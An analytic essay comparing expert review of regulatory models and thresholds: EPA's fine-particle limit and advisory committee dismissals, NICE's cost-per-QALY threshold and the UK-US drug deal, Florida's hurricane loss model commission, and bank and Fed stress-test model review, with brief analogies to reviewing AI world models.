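In December 2020, EPA Administrator Andrew Wheeler kept the annual limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. The committee members who agreed with him thought the link between fine particles and death was still too uncertain to justify a lower limit. Those who wanted a lower limit pointed to studies that found harm in places where the air already met the existing one.

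The next Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee in March 2021, along with the Science Advisory Board. He said the grant rule and the loss of the specialist panels had damaged the integrity of EPA's advice, and he invited the dismissed members to reapply. Cox and another dismissed adviser sued, arguing that the new committees included nobody from industry, although federal law requires advisory bodies to be fairly balanced. A judge declined to suspend the committees' work.

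Courts had already found the grant rule unlawful, so Regan had better grounds than a change of government. But his opponents could fairly say that one camp had replaced another. The new chair, biostatistician Elizabeth Sheppard, had belonged to the disbanded panel and been a plaintiff in one of the lawsuits against the grant rule. Frey took a senior post at EPA.

The new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most members recommended 8 to 10, the same range as the unofficial group, while a minority preferred 10 to 11. In 2024 Regan chose 9. The D.C. Circuit explains that he and Wheeler had read the evidence differently.

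| | 2020 (Wheeler) | 2024 (Regan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee's view of the 12 µg/m³ limit | No agreement | Unanimous that it was too high |
| Recommended range | None agreed | 8–10 (majority), 10–11 (minority) |
| Benchmark taken from the studies | Average of the study means, 13.5 | Lowest study mean, 9.3 |
| Limit chosen | 12 | 9 |

A study mean is the average concentration of fine particles that a study reports. Researchers are most confident of the link between pollution and deaths near that level. Wheeler averaged the means of the American studies that used pollution monitors and got 13.5. The existing limit of 12 was below that, so he considered it safe enough. Regan took the lowest mean from the key American studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below it. Wheeler's method gives less weight to studies that found harm in cleaner air. Regan's method lets a single study largely determine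 the limit, which makes more sense for avoiding a missed danger than for avoiding action on a mistaken result.

Regan also had new evidence from studies that Wheeler had not considered, including the one with the mean of 9.3. Some of these studies allowed more fully for other causes of death. One of the two scientists who served on both committees had supported the limit of 12 in the earlier review but later found it inadequate. That change of mind is hard to attribute to the change of members, so the committees' advice did not differ purely because of who had appointed them.

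Industry groups argued that Regan's own reasoning supported a limit of 10 µg/m³ rather than 9. EPA had acknowledged that a limit 15 to 18 per cent above the study means, or about 10.7 to 11.0 µg/m³, would generally keep people's exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. Regan replied that he also wanted to protect people who live where the air is dirtiest. The two sides could agree on every measurement and still differ over whether the limit should protect people in general or the most exposed. The same question arises when a world model for an AI system averages harm over a whole population.

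### The limit after the dismissals of 2025

On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, EPA dismissed every member of the air committee and the Science Advisory Board. The agency said it wanted to reverse their politicisation under President Biden and planned to seek new nominations. Regan had given a similar reason four years earlier. The charge had some basis in the committee's recent history, but even the states challenging the new limit in court did not accuse its members of improper motives.

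Dismissing the advisers did not change the limit. To change it through a new rule, EPA would have had to invite public comment and explain any important departure from the committee's recommendations. EPA told the D.C. Circuit more than once that it intended to begin this process, but in November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike down the 2024 limit. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* notes that this would have let EPA avoid making a new rule. EPA would also not have had to explain why the dismissed committee was wrong.

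EPA now agreed with the industry groups that had sued over the limit. It argued that Regan had changed the limit between the regular five-year reviews without the "thorough review" that the Act requires, and that he had unreasonably ignored costs. On 26 June 2026 all three judges rejected both arguments. They observed that the word "thorough" appears only in the sentence about the five-year reviews, and that requiring a thorough review for every change would stop EPA from responding promptly to new science. The Supreme Court's 2001 decision ruled out the argument about costs.

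The judges asked whether Regan had explained his choice of 9, and they counted the committee's unanimous advice among his reasons. They did not find that 9 was the only acceptable number. The members' written advice still helped to defend the limit against the agency, which had dismissed them 17 months earlier.

Business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to review the decision. In *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that EPA bypassed the review Congress requires, and that the limit is hard to meet and restricts investment in critical infrastructure. The court had not announced by mid-November whether it would hear the case, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026).

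The limit has little practical effect until EPA identifies the areas that breach it, because only then must states draw up plans to clean them up. EPA missed its deadline for identifying these areas, and in July a federal court in California ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). Jones writes that EPA began consulting the states in October while maintaining that nobody should implement the limit.

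The June ruling may also help the present EPA. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) points out that the agency now knows it can revisit a limit early without a full review. It would still have to explain any important departure from the committee's recommendations, but the current Administrator can appoint the committee's members.

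## Britain's drug appraisal institute and the price of a healthy year

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for a new medicine. It must consider costs, unlike the EPA, which American law forbids to do so when it sets a limit on air pollution. For most of its 26 years, NICE judged medicines against a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise that threshold as part of a trade deal with the United States.

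### The cost-effectiveness ratio

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent, so ten years at 60 per cent of full health count as 6 QALYs. A drug that raises those ten years to 80 per cent adds 2 QALYs. According to NICE, the percentages come from surveys in which members of the public judge how good or bad different states of health would be.

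The cost-effectiveness ratio divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra health it produces:

ratio = (cost of new treatment − cost of current treatment) / (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current treatment)

If the drug costs £60,000 more than current treatment, its ratio is £60,000 / 2, or £30,000 per QALY. That is the top of the old range, where NICE's committees wanted good reasons to approve a drug, and the middle of the new range of £25,000 to £35,000. If the threshold were a flat £20,000, the drug would fail. The same evidence supports opposite verdicts under different thresholds, as it did for the chemical plant that met the British limit on accidents but not the Dutch one.

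The survey answers can matter as much as the threshold. In 2026 NICE adopted values from a new survey with a more detailed questionnaire. Suppose the new survey puts the patient's health at 70 per cent without the drug and 82 per cent with it, instead of 60 and 80. The drug then adds only 1.2 QALYs, and its ratio rises to £50,000 per QALY. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve quality of life but don't extend survival.

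### Who checks the company's model

The company that makes a drug submits its trial results to NICE along with an economic model, often a large spreadsheet. The model projects the costs and health of patients on the new drug and on current treatment, usually for the rest of their lives. Trials rarely last that long, so the company has to make assumptions about what happens afterwards, and it has an interest in assuming that the benefit lasts.

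An academic group from outside NICE, under contract to the government's health research funder rather than the company, then examines the submission. It receives the working model, not just a description. The academics look for errors, replace assumptions they find weak and report how the ratio changes. For example, if the company assumed that the drug's benefit never fades, and a more cautious assumption cuts the gain from 2 QALYs to 1.5, the ratio rises from £30,000 to £40,000.

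An independent committee of doctors, economists, lay people and others hears from patients, carers and clinical experts and decides which assumptions are most plausible. If the committee is inclined to reject the drug, NICE publishes draft guidance for consultation, and the company can answer the criticisms or offer a lower price. After the final draft, the company and other formal participants can appeal only on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached an unreasonable conclusion from the evidence.

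A company therefore builds the model but does not choose who checks it, and the people who check it do not make the decision. Developers of AI systems could submit their world models on similar terms. But the academics have only weeks to work on each submission, so they mostly adjust the company's model instead of building their own. NICE publishes their report with confidential prices blacked out, so outsiders often can't recalculate the ratio.

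The NHS in England must by law make funding available for the treatments the committee recommends. NICE (2025) said that it recommended 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated, or about 70 a year.

### Where the threshold came from

If the NHS spends £60,000 on one patient's drug, it cannot spend that money on anyone else. NICE's manual therefore says the threshold should reflect opportunity cost, meaning the health that other patients lose when money moves to the new drug. If the NHS produces one QALY for every £30,000 it spends elsewhere, the patient who gets the drug gains 2 QALYs and other patients lose 2.

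According to *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026), the range of £20,000 to £30,000 emerged from judgement in NICE's early years rather than from any measurement of this loss, partly because nobody had the evidence.

Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York who once sat on NICE's appraisal committee, later led an attempt to measure how much the NHS spends to produce a QALY. His team used differences in how much local health authorities spent on conditions such as cancer and heart disease to estimate how many deaths extra spending prevented, then converted the result into QALYs. In a 2015 study, they concluded that the NHS produced a QALY for about £13,000. At that rate, the £60,000 spent on the drug could have given other patients about 4.6 QALYs. The drug gains 2, so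 buying it leaves patients as a whole about 2.6 QALYs worse off.

The estimate depends on some large inferences. Local records show who died but contain much less about quality of life, so the researchers had to infer most of the quality-of-life part. They also had to adjust for spending, which tends to be higher in places with sicker people. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues respond that later studies, using other methods and data, also put the figure well below £20,000. But Claxton co-wrote all three of the studies they cite for this, so the agreement is weaker support than three separate teams would provide.

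Drug companies argued instead that NICE should raise the threshold because inflation had eroded its value since 1999. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that the threshold is a measure of how much health the NHS gets for its money, not a price, and that it need not follow inflation because treatments and patients' needs change. This reply is sound if the threshold is meant to measure the health lost elsewhere when the NHS pays for a new treatment, but the original range never measured that.

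### Severe illness and the Citizens Council

Since 2022, NICE has given extra weight to QALYs gained by patients with severe conditions, multiplying them by 1.2, or by 1.7 for the most severe. With the higher weight, the drug's 2 QALYs count as 3.4, and its ratio falls from £30,000 to about £17,600. NICE judges severity by the healthy life that patients lose despite current treatment, both as a number of QALYs and as a share of what they could otherwise expect. Young patients can lose more QALYs because they have more years ahead of them, but an old person close to death can still qualify by losing a large share. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a separate threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

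No trial can show that a severely ill patient's QALY is worth 1.7 times another patient's. NICE had looked for public guidance on questions like this almost from the start. In 2002 it created the Citizens Council, 30 people chosen to reflect the population of England and Wales in age, sex, ethnicity and other respects. NICE excluded people who worked for the health service or the drug industry. The members met for a few days at a time, questioned experts who disagreed with one another, and reported to NICE's board.

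In 2006 NICE asked the council about the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger of death whatever the cost. Most members thought NICE should follow such a rule in exceptional cases, but NICE refused. It argued in the 2008 edition of *Social Value Judgements*, its guide to the principles behind its decisions, that paying for a rescue could deprive other patients of care they needed, and that it had to consider those patients even though nobody knew who they were.

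NICE had, however, adopted the council's earlier advice on age. The members said that NICE should not value health more at one age than at another, but could take age into account where it affects how well a treatment works. NICE may have accepted the advice that suited its methods and rejected the advice that did not, though two cases are too few to prove this. Either way, it had to explain its refusal in print.

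NICE later replaced the council with a programme called NICE Listens. The institute still chooses the questions, but it recruits a new group of people for each topic, such as health inequalities. A new group has had no time to grow close to the institute, though it also has no experience of earlier topics.

### The trade deal of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the government announced that the threshold would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000. In return, the United States would charge no tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports for at least three years. Britain also agreed to take back less of drug companies' NHS revenue through rebates and to increase spending on new medicines from about 0.3 per cent of GDP to 0.6 per cent over a decade, according to Pulse's *UK-US price deal sees increase to NICE threshold on new medicines*. The change came after intense American pressure and warnings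 from large drug companies that they might move investment out of Britain, according to Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, and did not follow any new evidence about the health service.

The government had no power to set the threshold it had agreed to, because by law NICE controlled its own methods and had to consult on changes to them. On 9 December the government proposed to let the health secretary direct NICE on the threshold, and to drop the duty to consult on changes that followed from such a direction. The Department of Health and Social Care's consultation document, *Changes to NICE regulations*, argues that ministers need the power so that the threshold can take account of industrial policy, economic growth and investment. The law would still forbid ministers from dictating the substance of NICE's guidance, so they could not order NICE to approve a particular drug.

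The consultation came eight days after the announcement, and no question covered whether £25,000 to £35,000 was the right range or whether ministers should have the power at all. The first question was whether the power should be limited to the standard threshold. Of the 203 respondents, 57 per cent disagreed, but for opposite reasons. Many wanted ministers to have no such power, while some businesses wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods, such as the discount rate. The RCGP, the family doctors' professional body, complained that either answer implied giving ministers control.

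The replies about consultation were easier to interpret, with about 76 per cent opposing the removal of NICE's duty to consult. The government responded in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a number ministers had already decided, though it could still ask how to put the change into practice. The government went ahead with both proposals, but confined the power to NICE's guidance on medicines and other treatments that the NHS must fund.

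NICE did not oppose the new threshold. Its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said the government was right to decide how much a tax-funded health service spends, and promised that independent committees would apply the new threshold as rigorously as the old one. NICE expected to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result. It does not routinely reopen old decisions, so a drug that narrowly failed before the change does not benefit unless its maker has good reason to request a new appraisal.

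### Parliament's part

The government used the negative procedure, under which regulations become law when a minister signs them and stay law unless either house votes to annul them within a set period, usually 40 days. In February 2026 a health minister, Zubir Ahmed, told Parliament that a House of Lords committee would scrutinise the policy's merits (Parallel Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence* (2026) reproduces the answer). On 17 March that committee reported that the government had not supplied enough information to make clear what the policy was for and how it would work. The regulations came into force a week later.

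In April the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which examines the legal quality of regulations for both houses, reported an "unusual or unexpected use" of the power under which ministers had made these regulations. Such findings are rare, and the committee's *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* records only four in a session when it examined 1,324 sets of regulations.

Members of both houses tabled motions against the regulations. The period for objections ended on 27 April, and two days later the parliamentary session closed and the motions lapsed, according to the timeline in UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). In June the Labour MP John McDonnell tabled a motion to revoke the regulations, and UK Parliament (2026) lists 18 signatures on his motion.

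Opponents have also begun a legal challenge to the deal. Dearden (2026) announced the first step in May, in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*. Just Treatment, the patients' group behind *Pharma greed kills*, was still campaigning against the deal in November.

### What the higher threshold costs

A higher threshold admits a few extra drugs and also lets companies charge more for drugs that NICE would have approved anyway. A drug that adds 2 QALYs could cost up to £60,000 more than current treatment at £30,000 per QALY, and can cost up to £70,000 more at £35,000. At the higher price, the patient gets the same benefit and the NHS has £10,000 less to spend on other patients.

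By 19 December the government had published no official estimate of what this would cost the NHS, according to the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank. The day before, the Office for Budget Responsibility had corrected its account of planned spending on branded medicines in response to the trust's questions. The government's impact assessment of the new power gave every cost as "N/A", on the grounds that only a later direction to NICE would have any effect. This is defensible as accounting, but the government had already announced the direction it meant to give.

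In July 2026 outside researchers Cross, Claxton and Hill estimated in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* that the whole deal would divert about £45 billion from other NHS care by 2036. According to the BMJ Group's summary, they calculated that this could cause 229,000 deaths, compared with 137,000 from covid-19 between March 2020 and June 2022. The estimate assumes the government provides no extra money to cover the cost.

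A published reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that the headline figure is as uncertain as the contested estimate it relies on of how much health NHS spending produces. The objection is fair. At £13,000 per QALY, £45 billion would buy about 3.5 million QALYs, but at £30,000 it would buy 1.5 million. Claxton's own figures vary too. In 2025 he and a colleague estimated that diverting £1 billion a year would lose nearly 120,000 QALYs, which implies a cost of about £8,400 each. But all of these figures imply a loss, so the deal's critics could be wrong by more than half about its size and still be right that other patients will lose health because of the deal if the budget does not grow.

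The drug companies' trade association estimates from early data that higher NICE thresholds could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Those patients will know which medicine helped them, but a patient who waits longer for surgery because the money went to medicines instead will probably never connect the delay with a trade agreement.

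### Ministers or experts

The government argues that it should set the threshold itself because the number determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and elected politicians should decide that. This argument has considerable merit. NICE's founders were unelected, the range they chose lasted for 26 years without good evidence behind it, and voters who disliked it had no minister to blame.

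Vallejo-Torres and colleagues think NICE has lost the independence that made it credible. They argue that the threshold should be an estimate of the health that other patients lose, an amount that a trade negotiation cannot change. They ask why analysts should calculate a drug's ratio so carefully if NICE then compares it with a negotiated figure.

The two sides disagree partly because the threshold combines an empirical estimate of how much health the NHS produces with £1 million and a value choice about whether to give up some of that health to protect exports or encourage drug research. Ministers have a better claim than economists to make that choice. But when the threshold changes, the number alone doesn't show whether the estimate or the value choice has changed. A minister who sets it at £35,000 may believe that the NHS needs that much to produce a QALY, or may accept £13,000 as the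 true figure and think the other benefits justify the lost health. The public should be able to tell which reason the minister had.

Members of Parliament now know that the health secretary is responsible for the threshold, which improves accountability. But they had no official estimate of the cost when the government announced the deal, and the motions that might have forced a vote lapsed, so the public has had little to judge the health secretary by so far.

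NICE could repair some of this by publishing two results for each drug, one against the ministers' threshold and one against the best estimate of the health displaced. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues already recommend that economists use estimates of displaced health in their evaluations. The first result would decide whether the NHS pays, and the second would show how much health other patients lose because of the ministers' choice, much as the Congressional Budget Office's second score showed the effect of the Senate's choice on its tax bill. Ministers have said that NICE will keep control of its other methods, so it may be free to do this, though it may be reluctant. The Department of Health and Social Care's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals* (July 2026) sets out how NICE has agreed to support economic growth.

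The threshold may come up for discussion again when the three years of guaranteed tariff relief end. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, published by the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation that the drug industry founded, welcomes the prospect of a review and calls for a more transparent and systematic process. Several respondents to the government's consultation asked for a published impact assessment with every future change to the threshold, but the government's response did not promise this.

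## Florida's commission on hurricane loss models

Insurers in Florida use computer models to estimate how much hurricane damage they will have to pay for. Private firms own most of these models and keep their workings secret. Since 1995 the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has examined them on the public's behalf, and an insurer that uses a model to justify its rates must use one the commission has accepted. The commission rules on the model itself, whereas NICE examines a drug company's model to decide about the drug.

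### Hurricane Andrew and the first models

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. Gray (2021), in *Hazardous simulations*, a sociological study based on 27 interviews, reports that the storm bankrupted 11 insurers and left about 16,000 homeowners with $465 million in unpaid claims, which the state had to cover. Insurers had assumed that the worst hurricane would cost them about $4 billion, but Andrew cost roughly four times as much. Mortgage lenders required windstorm cover, so Florida's housing market would be in danger if the surviving insurers left.

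One modelling firm, AIR, had come close to the right figure. Its founder, Karen Clark, had records of only about 150 hurricanes that had hit the American coast since 1900, too few for ordinary insurance statistics. Her program took features of those storms, such as their central pressure, speed and direction, and recombined them at random into tens of thousands of artificial storms. Such a model calculates the damage each storm would do to the insured houses. If a house suffers $40 million of damage over 20,000 simulated years, its average annual loss is $2,000, and the insurer includes that amount in the premium.

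Consumer groups helped persuade regulators to adopt hurricane loss models. A price based on a century of storms already allows for the next disaster, so insurers would have no reason to raise it right after one. The legislature wanted someone to check the models first. The current version of the commission's founding law, the Florida Legislature's *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025), calls for expert evaluation "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals" and to keep rates from being excessive or inadequate.

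### Twelve seats, five of them empty

The law specifies who can fill each of the commission's 12 unpaid seats. Five go to people who hold other posts: the state's insurance consumer advocate, the head of emergency management, the president of the state-run insurer Citizens, the head of the state's hurricane catastrophe fund, and an actuary who advises that fund. The insurance regulator appoints one of its own actuaries, and the governor appoints a structural engineer. Florida's elected Chief Financial Officer appoints the other five: an actuary from a large insurer and four university experts, one each in insurance finance, statistics, computing and meteorology. He can remove these five early only for cause.

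This protects individual members better than the rules for America's air quality advisers, whom a new EPA head can dismiss all at once. But the five members appointed by the Chief Financial Officer lose their seats when that officer leaves office. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) shows all five seats vacant on 1 November 2025, a few months after a new Chief Financial Officer took over. Two years earlier, according to the 2023 report, professors at Florida State University held the finance and statistics seats, and one of them chaired the commission.

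The vacancies may only reflect slow appointments, but they left the commission with seven members, five of whom run or work for state bodies. Two of those bodies, Citizens and the catastrophe fund, use hurricane models to set their own prices. An official who wanted a weaker commission could leave seats empty without having to dismiss anyone.

Once the commission accepts a model, an insurer can use it to support a request for higher rates but may not adjust it. The Office of Insurance Regulation still decides whether to allow the rates, so the commission controls only which estimates of hurricane damage insurers may use to justify them.

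### From submission to vote

The commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The standards cover meteorology, statistics, damage to buildings, actuarial work and software, as well as general matters such as the qualifications of a modelling firm's staff. The firm submits a public document that explains how its model meets each standard and includes forms that give, for example, the average loss in every ZIP code. Commission members list the gaps at a public meeting, and the firm must fill them by a deadline or wait for the next round.

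A professional team of statisticians, meteorologists, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists then reviews the model. The team first sends the firm a detailed letter of questions, like the one that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2023) printed in its report on the modelling firm RMS. It then visits the firm to inspect code, data and insurance claims. It also supervises runs of the model, because a firm could otherwise recalibrate it to produce results the commission would like. Team members may say that a model fails a standard, but not how to fix it. When they leave, they must confirm that they have deleted all secret material and notes from their computers.

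Florida's open-meetings law let competitors sit in the audience or read the transcript, so the firms refused to discuss trade secrets with the commission. In 2005 the legislature allowed the commission to close the part of a meeting where trade secrets are discussed. *OGSR/Hurricane or Flood Loss Models* (2019), a Florida Senate staff analysis, examines a bill to keep this exemption, which was due to lapse. The legislature made it permanent that year. In the closed session, the firm hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them before anyone leaves the room. The law requires the session to be recorded but keeps the recording from the public.

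Members must vote in public, so after a closed session they return to the open meeting, go through the standards one by one and vote by roll call. The model must meet every standard that applies to it. A firm whose model fails can appeal. Acceptance under the 2025 standards lasts until November 2029.

Homeowners can therefore find out how each member voted and read the firm's public submission, but they can't see some of the evidence that persuaded the members. They also have little chance of changing a standard. Anyone proposing a change must send draft wording and a statement of the problem at least ten business days before the meeting, and the chair may decline to consider it. Modelling firms can do this far more easily than homeowners, but at a meeting in September 2007 the commission rejected nearly all the changes the firms had suggested, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission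 On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007).

### A century of storms or the next five years

Four major hurricanes hit Florida and Alabama in 2004, and Katrina devastated New Orleans the following year. RMS, one of AIR's main rivals, then switched its main estimate of how often hurricanes would strike from the average since 1900 to a forecast for the next five years.

There was a scientific case for this. *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*, by RMS researchers Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat, described a marked rise in Atlantic hurricanes since 1995, especially the strongest ones. Scientists generally attributed the rise to swings in sea temperature that last for decades, and some suspected that climate change was contributing. In 2001 government hurricane researchers had predicted that the high activity would last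 another 10 to 40 years. During such a period, an average that includes quiet decades would underestimate the number of hurricanes.

The way RMS arrived at its number was less convincing. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John 2010), a newspaper investigation, describes a four-hour meeting in a Bermuda hotel in October 2005. RMS asked four scientists it had chosen how many hurricanes to expect. They gave four different answers, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. The expected number of major hurricanes reaching the United States rose 43 per cent, from 0.63 to 0.90 a year. Jim Elsner, one of the four, said later that they had been "winging it". His research suggested that storms would shift north towards the Carolinas, but RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida.

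Expected insurance losses rose by an average of 40 per cent across the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast, according to RMS's own figures in Claims Journal (2006). An increase of that size would raise a house's average annual loss from $2,000 to $2,800.

RMS submitted the model to the commission, whose professional team found that it did not meet several standards. Howard Eagelfeld, a commission member, told Claims Journal (2007) that no rule absolutely excluded a five-year model, but that the team could not verify RMS's method of questioning experts and had doubts about how it had chosen them. RMS withdrew the model in May 2007 rather than argue its case before the full commission. It resubmitted a version based on the average since 1900, which the commission accepted in June. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (2007) reports that RMS maintained the standards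 had required the historical average all along. If so, the five-year model would have failed even if RMS had chosen its experts well.

The forecast still affected what Floridians paid. In PropertyCasualty360's *Fla OKs Eqecat, AIR, Delays RMS 6.0 Model* (2007), an RMS vice president recommended the five-year version for managing risk and the historical one for compliance in Florida. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, did not need the commission's approval for their models, and at least six were already using the new numbers to price contracts in January 2006. The agency that rates insurers' finances also adopted the forecast, and by that measure the industry was $82 billion short of capital. Insurers passed the cost of reinsurance on to their customers. Gray found that this cost can make up a third of a premium in the coastal markets of Florida, Louisiana and Texas.

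### Who pays for a wrong forecast

No major hurricane reached the United States between 2006 and 2010. Critics took this as proof that RMS was wrong, while RMS replied that one quiet period proved nothing. If hurricanes arrive independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt), or e^(−5r) for five years.

| | Average since 1900 | RMS forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
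| Major hurricanes a year | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Expected in five years | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Chance of none in five years | 4 per cent | 1 per cent |

The quiet spell is evidence against RMS's forecast, under which it was about a quarter as likely as under the historical average. But it was unlikely under the historical average too. Over 40 years, the historical rate would produce about 25 major hurricanes and RMS's rate about 36, and chance could easily shift either total by five or six. It would take decades to tell the rates apart with any confidence, and the busy period might be over by then.

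Regulators had to choose a rate long before that, and the choice depended partly on which mistake they most wanted to avoid. If the rate is too low, insurers may fail after a bad season and leave other policyholders or taxpayers to pay. If it is too high, families pay too much every year, and some lose their coverage or their homes. The consumer groups also considered the industry's position unfair, because they had supported the models in return for a promise of stable prices, and insurers now wanted to abandon the long record just after two expensive years.

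The industry's later behaviour supports their suspicion. In 2008 RMS asked seven experts to rank 39 climate models, and its estimate fell from 0.90 to 0.80. A reinsurance broker told St. John that many clients who had quickly adopted the higher figure disregarded the lower one.

Florida's decision also affected other coastal states, because most of them lack the expertise to review such models and so follow the commission. South Carolina later banned short-term models. The commission's 2025 standards are more flexible and let a firm adjust the historical record for climate change if it can justify the adjustment with current scientific literature. This is a better rule than a ban, since warming may make the past a poorer guide to the future, but it requires the commission to judge the sort of evidence that divided scientists in 2006.

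### What acceptance means

By law the commission decides whether models are "accurate or reliable", but the law doesn't define either word. The commission has defined an accurate model as one that meets its standards, adding that accuracy "cannot necessarily mean" an exact match with known facts. It has defined a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results each time, without any inherent or known bias.

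These definitions suit forecasts of rare events, but they differ greatly from what a homeowner would understand by "accurate". Weinkle and Pielke (2017) argue in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* that there is no single true measure of hurricane risk. Modellers must choose among conflicting scientific theories, so each model includes a position on which knowledge matters and how much risk society should manage. Weinkle (2013) concluded in her dissertation, *The Prediction Racket*, that without a way to judge the models' scientific quality, people in rate disputes use them simply as political tools to support the rates they already want.

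Pielke was one of RMS's seven experts in 2008. He later ranked the 39 climate models with a random number generator and got nearly the same forecast as the panel. RMS's choice of candidate models had largely determined the forecast before the experts began.

Weinkle's conclusion goes too far. Reviewers can compare a model with past insurance claims, and the standards require them to. After the storms of 2004 and 2005, such comparisons showed that models had missed 30 to 60 per cent of losses in some coastal counties, mainly because insurers had poor data on the buildings they covered. The team's main objections to RMS's forecast concerned its method and would have been just as valid if the forecast had lowered premiums.

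The frequency of major hurricanes is much harder to check, and acceptance does little to narrow the uncertainty about it. The commission accepted six models under its 2023 standards. It reviews each model separately, so it does not have to explain why two accepted models give different losses for the same house. An insurer may not alter a model, but it can choose which accepted one to use. Acceptance removes some bad models and gives regulators a number they can lawfully use, but it does not show that the number is accurate.

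### The state's own model

Florida also pays for its own model, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model. Several universities built it, and it had cost nearly $2.7 million by 2007. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, insurers must supply data on their losses for the model. The regulator uses it to check insurers' requests for higher rates, and insurers may use it too.

The law required the public model to go through the same review as the private ones, and it too had failed to win approval when RMS withdrew its forecast. The commission later accepted the public model and has accepted it in every round since. In 2007 an RMS vice president complained that the public model showed higher losses than any other. He worked for a competitor, but his complaint is evidence against the suspicion that a state would build a model just to keep premiums down.

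With its own model, the regulator doesn't have to rely on an insurer's word. If an insurer's chosen model estimates the average loss on a house at $2,800 and the public model estimates it at $2,000, the regulator knows there is a difference to explain. The Congressional Budget Office's own baseline gave Congress a similar check in 2025. But the public model has to meet the same standards as the private ones, so if those standards rest on a mistaken view of storm frequency, both models can agree and be wrong, and the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

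### Effective challenge inside banks

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the regulator of national banks asked banks to put their models through "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model, lacks competence if they cannot follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if managers can ignore them.

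Florida's professional team does well on these tests. The state funds the commission's work, so the team does not depend on the modelling firms for its pay. Its members cover all the relevant fields, and RMS abandoned its submission after the team's findings. The team's influence ends with the rate filing, though, so RMS could keep selling the forecast to reinsurers. Reviewers inside a bank can follow a model further. Under the 2011 guidance, they were expected to keep checking it after approval, including whether staff were using it for something it was not built for.

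Florida homeowners can at least watch the commission vote, whereas bank reviews have the disadvantage of being almost entirely hidden from the public. A bank's reviewers are usually its own employees, and supervisors keep what they learn about the bank confidential.

### Should the Fed publish its stress tests?

The Federal Reserve also uses secret models to estimate each year how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The results help determine how much capital the banks must hold. For years the Fed published descriptions of these models, but without enough detail for a bank to reproduce its result. Banks objected that this prevented them from contesting the calculations.

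The Fed's main defence was that banks would game a published model. Suppose the model applies a 6 per cent recession loss to all business loans with a certain credit rating, when loans to hotels would lose 10 per cent and loans to food wholesalers 3 per cent. A bank that knows this can move its money from wholesalers to hotels, which pay more interest. The bank becomes riskier, but its predicted loss stays the same. Dutch political parties similarly gamed the planning bureau's model. The Fed also worried that banks would copy its models and all make the same mistakes.

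Publication can also make a model hard to change. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen studied the stress test that a federal regulator applied to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before the 2008 crisis. The regulator had published the model in detail as a formal rule and then never updated its estimates of how often borrowers default. The test badly underestimated the companies' losses when house prices fell. It also assumed too small a fall in prices, so publication was at most part of the cause.

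Secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out mistakes. If the Fed's 6 per cent is wrong, banks may hold too much capital or too little for years. In 2019 the Fed compromised by publishing the losses its models produced for groups of loans and for invented portfolios. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the law entitled the public to comment on the models. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments before making major changes to them. Michael Barr, a member of its board, opposed the plan because he thought it would weaken the tests.

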